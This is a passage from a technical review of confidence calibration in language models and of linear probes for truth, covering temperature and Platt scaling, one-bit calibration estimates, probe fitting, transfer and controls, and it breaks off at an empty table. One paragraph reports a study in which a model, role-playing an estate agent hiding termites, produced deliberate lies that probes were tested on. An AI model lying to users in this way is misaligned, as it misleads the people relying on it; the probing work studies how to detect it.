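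In *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024) tested this method on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They used 2,541 questions for fitting and 10,156 for testing, all from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared the method with temperature scaling over a wide range of temperatures, using both the probability of "Yes" over the full vocabulary and its probability when only "Yes" and "No" are considered.

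The best temperature depended on the answer tokens and on which probability was being calibrated. For answer tokens that begin with a space, it was about 1.8 for the full-vocabulary probability and about 33 for the two-answer probability. At a temperature of 33, even a logit gap of 10 gives a probability of only 0.58, so the calibration error may be low only because the probabilities fall into one or two bins. For tokens without a leading space, no temperature calibrated the full-vocabulary probability.

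Venn–Abers prediction had a low ECE for both sets of tokens at every temperature above 1, and the AUROC stayed about the same. The method is stable because dividing all gaps by the same number preserves their order, and isotonic regression uses only that order. At very low temperatures the probabilities cluster at 0 and 1, and all the methods did poorly.

Giovannotti and Gammerman did not test Platt scaling, so their experiment does not show that Venn–Abers prediction is better than Platt scaling. Part of the advantage of Venn–Abers prediction over temperature scaling may come from its ability to correct an offset, which Platt scaling can also do but temperature scaling cannot.

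### When the share of true items changes

A repair learned on one set of items builds in that set's share of true statements. If the share was π and becomes π′, the corrected log-odds are

new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(π′) − logit(π)

where logit(π) = log(π/(1 − π)). This follows from Bayes' rule, in which the share of true items enters as a separate term. For the invented model, a gap of 5.5 means a probability of 0.73 on a balanced set. If 10% of the statements are true, the correction is −2.20 and the probability falls to 0.23.

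The correction matters when comparing published results. Kadavath and colleagues paired each correct answer with one randomly chosen wrong answer, so half of their true/false items were true. Plaud and colleagues turned each four-option question into four statements, one true and three false. If the gaps were distributed the same way within each class in both designs, a gap that gave a calibrated probability of 0.5 in the first would give 0.25 in the second.

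The formula works only if true and false items each produce the same distribution of gaps as before. It fails if the new statements are also harder, or if the prompt has changed. It also applies only to the probability that a statement is true, not to confidence that the model's answer is correct. When true statements become more common, "True" answers become more reliable and "False" answers less so, and adding a single constant to the model's confidence can't correct for both.

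### What experiments have found

In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues converted the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, into true/false questions and tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on them. The largest model was well calibrated except for probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Calibration generally improved with model size.

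The model had more trouble judging its own answers. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie near the boundary of what it accepts as valid, whereas a wrong option from someone else is easier to reject. Worked examples helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than the separation of right from wrong answers. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them also helped, at least for questions with short answers.

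They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on trivia. Its ranking of questions carried over to arithmetic much better than its calibration did. On arithmetic, it separated the questions it could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Including arithmetic in the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042 and raised the AUROC only to 0.987.

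Kadavath and colleagues then ran what they call a quick experiment on a model post-trained with human feedback. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on three separate evaluations, as one would expect if post-training had mainly enlarged the differences between logits. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that a temperature cannot undo.

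Newer results are much less favourable. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. The models wrote long answers and then labelled them true or false. Many models assigned a P(True) close to 1 almost every time, and the calibration plots showed no meaningful relation between P(True) and correctness.

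The same study compared base and post-trained versions of five model families on multiple-choice questions. In most families, though not Mistral, the post-trained model put nearly all the probability on one option. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more spread-out probabilities and were calibrated about as well as their base models or better, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this split but could not test it.

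In one comparison of scores for long answers, only the share of ten attempts that reached the same conclusion was well calibrated. Computing this share takes ten times as much generation, and it can still be high for a wrong answer if the model repeats the same mistake.

Phalod found that P(True) can be an excellent guide to correctness in one setting and harmful in another. The models answered multiple-choice questions and then judged their own answers. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The comparison score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, converted to a probability across the options.

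| Model | ARC-Challenge, answer tokens | ARC-Challenge, P(True) | TruthfulQA, answer tokens | TruthfulQA, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.363 |

At a 10% error rate, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 46% of ARC-Challenge questions using P(True), compared with 1% using the answer-token score. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA was below 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to receive a higher P(True) than its correct ones. Rewording the request as an audit raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

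In some settings P(True) improved the ranking but worsened the Brier score or ECE. Such a score can still help decide which questions to leave unanswered, but its values need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities.

Kim and Kang, whose experiment with fixed answers and changing prompts was described earlier, measured the probability of the answer's own tokens rather than P(True). They tested five models on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations. When the answer followed a bare question, the average score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of them. When the answer followed the prompt that had produced it, the average score was above the model's accuracy in all 20.

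The average ECE was nevertheless 0.31 in both cases. Within a single combination, changing the context moved the ECE by 0.29 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. The direction depended on accuracy, because the score should be low when the model is usually wrong and high when it is usually right. Where accuracy was below 50%, the bare question always gave the lower ECE. Estimating ECE differently changed the comparison by at most 0.03.

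As with the corrections for answer bias, a repair fitted with one prompt does not carry over to another. Kim and Kang recommend setting any threshold in the exact context where the score will be used and reporting the full prompt, including the chat template.

### Why the findings differ

Post-training explains part of the contrast between 2022 and 2026. Kadavath and colleagues got their good results with base models, and Müller and colleagues found that post-trained models were usually worse calibrated than base models from the same family. Laubrock's measurements, described earlier, are consistent with this, since post-training widened the spread of the gaps without improving sensitivity.

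The tasks also differ in difficulty, since rejecting a randomly chosen wrong option is easier than finding an error in a long argument that the model has just written. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration deteriorated when the model judged its own short answers without examples, so some of the decline would probably have appeared with longer answers even without post-training. No single study varies all of these factors, so their relative importance is unknown.

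Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Crowded scores can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although Müller and colleagues argue that such scores have lost the information needed to do so and that no recalibration can help. In the invented model above, 98% of the items have a P(True) over 0.9, and a plot with ten bins would look just as hopeless. But the model's AUROC is 0.92, and Platt scaling repairs its calibration completely, because gaps of 4 and 6 are easy to distinguish even though both give probabilities above 0.98.

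Müller and colleagues' summary measure is the correlation between the midpoint of each bin and the accuracy in that bin, with all non-empty bins weighted equally. If nearly all scores are close to 1, this correlation depends mostly on bins with very few items. They also report AUROC values but do not use them to judge the methods. Histograms of the logit gap for right and wrong answers would show whether the information about correctness is gone or only compressed near 1.

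Crowding can also make ECE misleadingly low. As Müller and colleagues point out, this happens when the scores collapse to a value near the model's average accuracy and so give no information about individual answers. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 has an ECE of zero.

### Measuring calibration from single answers

All of these checks need probabilities, which many commercial services hide. Some services let users add a constant to the logit of a chosen token, and Plaud and colleagues use this option to measure calibration anyway.

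Suppose the hidden gap for a statement is 2, so P(True) is 0.88. To test whether P(True) is at least 0.8, the program subtracts logit(0.8) = 1.39 from the logit of "True". The gap becomes 0.61 and the model still answers "True". To test for 0.9, the program subtracts 2.20. The gap becomes −0.20 and the answer changes to "False". In general, the model answers "True" exactly when

g − logit(t) ≥ 0, which is the same as P(True) ≥ t

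This requires the model to pick the most likely token and to choose only between the two answers. Plaud and colleagues restricted the choice to the two answers by adding 50 to both of their logits, which leaves the gap unchanged. In 4,000 trials with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, every reply was one of the two answers and matched the hidden probability.

Repeating the test at different thresholds would reveal the gap itself, but would take several requests per item. Plaud and colleagues instead make one request per item and estimate the calibration of the whole set. They divide the items at random into groups and test each group at a different threshold. They then estimate the share of items in a bin by subtracting the share that passes the upper threshold from the share that passes the lower one, even though the two shares come from different items.

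For the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, suppose 50 of 100 items pass the test at 0.6, and 40 of those 50 are true. In another group of 100, 30 items pass at 0.8, and 27 of those are true. The bin should therefore contain about 20% of all items, of which 65% (13 in 20) are true. The middle of the bin is 0.7, so the bin contributes 0.20 × (0.65 − 0.70) = −0.01. A negative value means the stated probabilities are too high. Summing the absolute values over all bins gives an estimate of the ECE.

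The Brier score is simpler to estimate. For each statement, the program draws a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and makes one request to test whether the statement's hidden probability p exceeds t. The statement scores 2(1 − t) if it is true but fails the test, 2t if it is false but passes, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all thresholds, a true statement scores the integral of 2(1 − t) from p to 1, which is its squared error, (1 − p)². A false statement similarly averages p².

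The resulting estimates are noisier. For the Brier score, the extra variance is at most 1/(3n) with n items, which corresponds to a standard error of at most 0.018 for 1,000 items. The log loss estimate can be far noisier if the model makes very confident mistakes, so Plaud and colleagues draw more of its thresholds close to 0 and 1. The ECE estimate improves more slowly with sample size than an ordinary ECE estimate. By their error bounds, ten times as many items reduce its squared error by a factor of 2.5, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary estimate.

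The comparison used BoolQ and statements made from MMLU questions, with the one-bit answers computed from the known gaps to save time. In six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, one-bit answers from one request per item gave a more accurate estimate of ECE than written percentages or single sampled answers, which also take one request per item. Recovering the gap by repeated tests took four or five requests per item to reach the same accuracy.

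The single answers are also enough to fit a temperature. With 1,024 questions for fitting, the method achieved on average more than 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling with full access to the probabilities. A temperature cannot correct an offset, but the same mathematics applies to any smooth repair that preserves the order of the scores, including Platt scaling with a positive slope.

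Plaud and colleagues offered "A" and "B" as labels for true and false. Swapping the letters changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 20 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4 for Gemma 2 9B. Plaud and colleagues therefore assigned the letters at random for each question. This balances the models' preference for one letter across the dataset but doesn't remove it from individual questions, so the measured calibration is for a mixture of two prompts. A system that always uses "A" for true may be calibrated quite differently and needs its own check.

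## Linear probes for truth: training, calibration and transfer

The previous sections dealt mainly with scores read from the model's answer tokens. A linear probe's result also depends on the researcher's choice of statements, token, layer and fitting method.

### Fitting a probe step by step

The true and false statements should be as similar as possible apart from their truth. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", one true and one false for each of several hundred cities. They drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

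For the token position, most researchers choose the end of the statement. Marks and Tegmark tested this choice on LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model a prompt that ended with a true statement about Toronto and stored its hidden states. They then copied these, one at a time, into a run on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", which made the statement false. The copies that changed the logit gap most came from the city name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on hidden states from the full stop at the end of the statement.

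The best token position can vary. In LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop carried this information for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad search all the tokens of a statement because a signal that appears at one word may be absent at the last token.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) chose the layer with the highest ratio of variance between true and false statements to variance within each class, which was layer 12 for Llama 3 8B. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found a peak at layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the older Llama-2-7B had a clear peak only for Spanish translations.

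Another option is to fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one. This comparison must use only the training data, because choosing a layer by its test accuracy inflates that accuracy. If 32 probes were independent and no better than chance, the best of them would classify about 60% of 100 balanced test statements correctly by luck. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller.

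The safe way to choose a layer is to divide the training statements into several parts, called folds. For each layer, the program trains a probe on all folds but one, scores it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until it has scored every fold. It then refits the probe at the layer with the best average score and runs it once on the test set. Statements about the same city belong in the same fold. If the probe is meant for new topics, each fold should be a single topic, and none of the folds should include the test topics.

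Before fitting the probe, the program usually standardises each entry of the hidden state by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training folds. Without this step, entries with small values need larger weights, and most fitting methods penalise large weights.

### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Logistic regression sets p = σ(w · h + b) and chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

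average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …)

The first part is the log loss, and the second is a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because hidden states have so many entries that, with 4,096 weights to adjust, some combination will separate almost any 1,116 sentences perfectly, whatever their labels. Doubling all the weights and the constant then moves every probability closer to the correct 0 or 1 and lowers the log loss. Without a penalty, the weights would grow indefinitely; the value of λ determines how large they get.

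The smallest possible example has one true statement at h = 1 and one false statement at h = −1.

| λ | Fitted weight | Probability for the true statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.995 |

All three probes rank statements identically and make the same classifications. Researchers can't tell from the training data which probability is right, because the probes classify every training item correctly. They need held-out items, either to choose λ by log loss or to fit Platt scaling afterwards.

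The difference of means requires no optimisation. Its weights are the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average hidden state of the false ones:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This gives a direction but neither a threshold nor a probability scale. If every hidden state were ten times larger, w would also be ten times larger and the score w · h would be a hundred times larger, even though the statements were the same. The sigmoid of the score is therefore not a meaningful probability until one fits a slope and an intercept.

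There is one case in which theory supplies the scale. If the hidden states in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, and m is the midpoint between the class means, the correct log-odds are

logit(π) + (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)

This is the many-dimensional version of the straight line derived earlier for the gap. Marks and Tegmark prove that, under these assumptions and with unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction, Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). In practice Σ is hard to estimate because, for vectors with 4,096 entries, it contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers.

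The difference of means and logistic regression give different directions when the direction encoding an unrelated property is not orthogonal to the one encoding truth. Suppose true statements have hidden states (1 + k, k) and false ones (−1 + k, k), where k measures something like sentence length and varies widely. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the effect of truth. But the first entry alone separates the statements badly, because it varies much more with k than with truth. Logistic regression moves towards the weights (1, −1), which cancel k and give every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1. These weights classify perfectly, but adding (1, −1) to a hidden state changes k as well as truth, so the difference of means is better for changing only what the model represents as true.

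### The logit lens

The logit lens lies between the final gap and a trained probe. It applies the readout direction to the hidden state h of an earlier layer:

lens gap = (u(True) − u(False)) · normalised h

| Measurement | Layer | Source of the weights | Labels needed to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | Last | Model's output vectors | None |
| Logit lens | Any | Model's output vectors | None |
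| Linear probe | Any | Labelled statements | Yes |

When Marks and Tegmark applied LLaMA-2-13B's readout to late hidden states at the end of the prompt, the tokens with the highest logits were "true", "True" and "TRUE". If a lens gap separates true from false statements at an intermediate layer, that is good evidence that the information is already in the form the output uses, because nobody fitted the direction to the labels.

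A lens gap that fails to separate true from false statements is much weaker evidence, because the information may lie in a different direction that a trained probe could find. The readout also depends on position. At the full stop inside the prompt, the next word is "This", from "This statement is:", so the readout there reflects how the text continues, which need not involve truth. The offset and spread of the lens gap can also change from layer to layer, so AUROC is better than the average gap for comparing layers.

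### Do truth probes transfer?

A probe that classifies statements about cities might detect truth, or it might detect something that correlates with truth in those statements, such as how probable the text is. A model assigns a higher probability to "Paris is in France" than to "Paris is in Peru". Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to separate truth from probability. They used the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, base models from 2023, and measured how closely truth correlated with the probability that the largest one assigned to each statement.

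| Statements | Correlation of truth with text probability |
|---|---|
| The city of [city] is in [country] | 0.85 |
| The city of [city] is not in [country] | −0.63 |
| The Spanish word [word] means [word] | 0.95 |
| The Spanish word [word] does not mean [word] | −0.89 |

The datasets also included 1,980 statements that one number is larger than another, 1,980 that one is smaller, and 3,000 that joined two statements about cities with "and" or "or". Three messier collections from earlier work added about 37,600 claims. The last set contained 10,000 texts that were neither true nor false, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely one.

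Probes transferred well in the two larger models. Those trained only on number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller", classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with every fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. Training on statements together with their opposites usually improved transfer. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did well where truth and probability coincide but worse than chance on some datasets where they conflict, so text probability cannot explain the success of the truth probes.

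Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the probe directions affect the model's answers. Each prompt contained two translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one and the words "This statement is:". They added the probe direction to the hidden states at the end of the new statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average hidden state for false statements would give the same probe output as the average hidden state for true statements.

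The outcome was D = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), using the full next-token probabilities and averaging over true and false statements separately. With D* for the value after the intervention, the normalised effects are

effect on false statements = (D*false − Dfalse) / (Dtrue − Dfalse)

effect on true statements = (D*true − Dtrue) / (Dfalse − Dtrue)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones. If D is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, an intervention that raises D for false statements to 0.38 has an effect of 0.98/1.4 = 0.7.

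In the table, the first number in each cell is the effect on false statements and the second the effect on true ones.

| Probe's training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
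| Larger than | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

In the four rows with factual training data, the difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, even though both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. We would expect this from the example with (2, 0) and (1, −1).

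An effect of around 0.5 may only mean that the intervention stopped the model from answering. D equals the answer mass multiplied by 2P(True) − 1, so it falls to zero if the model stops answering. With the invented values above, such an intervention would score 0.43 on false statements and 0.57 on true ones, but it could not produce effects near 1.

Even those large effects might arise because the vector simply makes the model lean towards TRUE, much as the concept injections raised the gap on unrelated questions. Adding such a vector would produce more TRUE answers and subtracting it would produce fewer, just as expected of a truth direction. Asking about a different statement in the same prompt, or reversing the question, could rule this out. Another reason for doubt is that the difference of means between likely and unlikely text (last row of the table) had effects of up to 0.70, although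 probes trained on that text classify truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability nearly coincide for the Spanish translations.

### Why negation can reverse a probe

Bürger and colleagues explain the trouble with negation by splitting the difference between true and false statements into two directions. They approximate each hidden state as

h ≈ topic mean + t G + t s P

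where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. G is a general truth direction that works for both kinds. P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. They estimate both by least squares.

Under this model, the difference between the class means is 2(G + P) for plain statements and 2(G − P) for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained only on plain statements points along G + P. Applied to negated statements, it separates the two class means by an amount proportional to

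(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

The probe therefore carries over to negated statements if G is longer than P, fails if they are equally long, and ranks false negated statements above true ones if P is longer. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in late layers. The AUROC close to 0 that Poulis and colleagues found in early layers matches the case where P is longer.

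In Llama 3 8B Instruct, G separated true from false statements, both plain and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. P had an AUROC near 1 for plain statements and near 0 for negated ones.

An AUROC this high does not determine the constant b, and Bürger and colleagues treat finding a value that generalises as a separate problem. To estimate G, they subtract each topic's average hidden state from the hidden states of its statements. For a new topic, that average has to come from a batch of unlabelled statements, and it shifts with the share of true items, as the mean gap does in batch centring. Plain and negated statements also need slightly different thresholds along G. To handle this, they compute a second score for whether the statement is negated and fit a logistic regression to the two scores.

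The best method depended on the test. On topics left out of the training data, logistic regression classified 94.6% of statements correctly, the two-score classifier 93.9%, and the difference of means 92.2%. Bürger and colleagues also had the model play roles, such as an estate agent who had a reason to hide termites, and sorted its replies by hand into 49 clear lies and 55 truthful answers. On these replies, the two-score classifier reached 93.8% and the difference of means 90.5%, but logistic regression reached only 79%, with a standard deviation of 8 points across training runs.

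The model affects transfer at least as much as the probe does. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The AUROC was above 0.5 on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. This is a low threshold, since an AUROC of 0.55 would pass, but the results suggest that the larger models represent truth in a way that depends less on the wording.

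### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on simple statements can judge answers to questions. They used Llama-3.1-8B and tested the probes on MMLU questions, each with the right answer and one wrong one, and on TriviaQA questions, each with 20 sampled answers. They measured AUROC, ECE and the Brier score.

The probes transferred to both. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved the ranking of answers, and on MMLU it hardly mattered whether three of the five examples were wrong. More examples improved calibration for only one probe, a linear support vector machine, and only on TriviaQA. This probe, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, also had the best AUROC and calibration overall, probably in part because it was the only one to which the researchers applied Platt scaling.

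They then used this probe to filter the TriviaQA answers, keeping those with a score above 0.5. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe kept 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it discarded about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. The filter was useful, but more than a third of the answers it kept were wrong.

Surprisingly, probes trained on MMLU itself generally ranked MMLU answers worse than probes trained on simple statements. One possible reason is that a model has not learned the answers to many MMLU questions, so the labels have little to do with its hidden states. It has almost certainly learned simple facts such as where Paris is.

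### Probes that predict correctness

A related type of probe predicts whether the model's own answer will be correct. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on an 8-billion-parameter model built to forecast news events. The model reasons, gives an answer and states its confidence as a percentage. On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe and the stated percentage ranked right and wrong answers about equally well (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts the model gave about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it gave about 75% came true 44% of the time.

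This probe projects each token's hidden state onto a few learned directions, multiplies the results in pairs, averages the products over the text and takes a weighted sum, so it is not linear in the hidden states. Probes that weighted some tokens more than others ranked forecasts about as well but were persistently overconfident. For another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, a plain linear probe on the average hidden state had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.287 for the model's written confidence.

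The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers fitted it to labelled forecasts but did not recalibrate the written percentages. Both scores ranked the forecasts equally well, so recalibrating the percentages might have removed most of the difference. On news from a different source, the probe's ECE rose to 0.140, still below the 0.178 of the written percentages.

The same study includes a fairer test on competition mathematics, which also recalibrates the rival scores on labelled data. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.083 and the best rival score had 0.270. For a version trained to state calibrated confidence, the recalibrated written percentages had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe had the higher AUROC for both models (0.894 against 0.752, and 0.929 against 0.865).

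Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared linear probes with P(True) before and after isotonic regression. In their version of P(True), the model sees only a question and says "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it can answer it. The target is the share of 100 sampled answers that are correct. The table gives Brier scores against that share for three of the seven datasets. GPQA contains very hard science questions.

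| Model | Dataset | P(True) | P(True), recalibrated | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | MATH | 0.139 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GPQA | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.325 | 0.148 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 0.112 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 0.342 | 0.124 | 0.157 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.244 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
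| gpt-oss-20b | MATH | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA | 0.193 | 0.118 | 0.146 |

The probe beat recalibrated P(True) in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset: all seven for Olmo, five for Qwen3 and two for gpt-oss. In several combinations, recalibrating P(True) removes most of the probe's advantage. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, recalibrating lowers the Brier score by 0.177, and switching to the probe lowers it by another 0.032.

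Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, predicted a similar target, the share of 50 attempts that a model gets right. For Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe's score at layer 21 correlated with this share at 0.80. They describe the internal signal as well calibrated, but a correlation cannot establish that, because a score that is 20 percentage points too high for every question would still correlate perfectly with accuracy.

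They also fitted a second probe to the model's written confidence. Its weights were almost at right angles to those of the first, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This fits their view that the model encodes the two quantities separately, but it is not conclusive. The probes used hidden states from different prompts, and even random directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

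### What a calibrated score refers to

Suppose a model has read 90 facts and 10 popular myths, all stated with equal assurance, and its hidden states for them are indistinguishable. A probe trained on correct labels will give all 100 statements a score of 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated because 90% of them are true. Yet the model may answer "True" to every one with a large logit gap. The 0.9 is the fraction of statements with such hidden states that are true in this dataset. That fraction would be lower in a dataset with a larger share of myths, even with the same model.

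Calibration is therefore a property of the probe and the data together. A calibrated probe output of 90% does not show that the model is 90% sure, or that it uses the information the probe finds. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using only simple, uncontroversial statements, and Bao and colleagues make a similar point about their own probes.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad address one part of this problem, statements that a model has no information about. They add a third class, "neither", for statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They train separate probes for true, false and neither, then convert the three scores into probabilities with a softmax.

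It then applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled items to turn the scores into a set of possible labels. A researcher can require, for example, that the set contain the right label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds on average over new items from the same source as the labelled ones. It does not make each probability accurate.

The tests covered 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Two-class probes often confidently labelled invented statements as true or false, even when conformal prediction let them abstain. These probes also transferred poorly between topics. The three-class probe made fewer of these confident errors and transferred better.

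Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites, and concluded that the two do not lie on a single axis. The design could produce part of this result, because the probe for "true" has to separate true statements from both false and invented ones. If the three groups sit at the corners of a triangle, the directions that pick out two of the corners are not opposites, even if true and false statements differ along a single line.

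A probe could also be responding to the odd spelling of invented names such as "Staakess" rather than to the model's lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad recommend checking the results on more natural examples, such as events after a model's training data ends.

### Controls

**Shuffled labels** test the fitting procedure. The researcher randomly shuffles the training labels, repeats every step, including the choice of layer, and scores the new probe against the real test labels. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, information about the test labels has leaked into the fitting, perhaps because the researcher chose the layer on the test set. Training accuracy can't reveal this leak, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit shuffled labels perfectly.

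A stricter control gives each city a random label that stays the same in training and test statements. A probe can predict these labels only by using the city's identity, since they have no other pattern. If a probe trained on the random labels is nearly as accurate as one trained on real truth labels, the latter's accuracy may also come from memorising labels for cities.

**Text-only baselines** test whether a probe's accuracy depends on the hidden states. A simple classifier is trained on the words of each statement, using the same training and test split as the probe. If it is as accurate as the probe, the dataset contains a verbal cue, like the odd spelling of "Staakess". For correctness probes, the cue may be how hard the question looks. The forecasting model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when its prompt contained the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% otherwise. A probe at the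 end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. A classifier trained on the text of the prompts would show how much of that performance comes from the question and the articles supplied with it.

A related control replaces the model's weights with random ones. When Bao and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and 164 statements about animals, the AUROC of their four probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. With about 50 test statements, 0.58 is within the range of chance. The probes therefore depended on what the model had learned in training.

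Testing a probe on **held-out topics** shows whether it relies on cues that work in only one topic. Bürger and colleagues removed their truth directions, G and P, from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what was left. It still separated true from false statements about cities, so the hidden states contain other features that correlate with truth in that topic. The new probe failed on other topics even after they added negated city statements to its training data, and a test on more city statements would not have revealed this.

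## When the probe and the answer disagree

A probe often separates true statements from false ones better than the model's own answers do. There are several possible explanations. The model may encode the correct answer without giving it, which researchers commonly describe as knowing more than it says. The model's threshold may also be in the wrong place, its reply may contain neither answer, or the probe may rely on a cue in the wording. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the model's cannot distinguish these cases.

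### Four measurements

Four measurements on the same labelled items help to show where information is lost between the hidden states and the reply.

| Measurement | How to compute it | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | Compare the model's text with the label | Replies that contain neither answer, and everything below |
| Accuracy of the forced choice | Use the sign of the logit gap as the answer | An offset, and everything below |
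| AUROC of the gap | Rank the items by logit gap | A readout direction that misses information, and everything below |
| AUROC of a held-out probe | Rank items of a kind the probe was not trained on | Information that is absent or not linear |

Accuracy and AUROC are on different scales. In the invented examples above, scores with an AUROC of 0.92 gave an accuracy of at most 84%, so a probe with that AUROC is not evidence of hidden knowledge in a model that already answers 84% of the items correctly.

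Labelled training data also give the probe an advantage over the logit gap.

### An early comparison

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared answers with linear probes in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both long obsolete. They used yes/no questions from BoolQ, SciQ science exam questions with one right and one wrong option, and true and false claims from CREAK. They also took a weighted average of the probabilities from the answer and the probe, choosing the weight on 500 separate items. A dash marks the two cases in which averaging did not help.

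| Dataset | Model | Answer | Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
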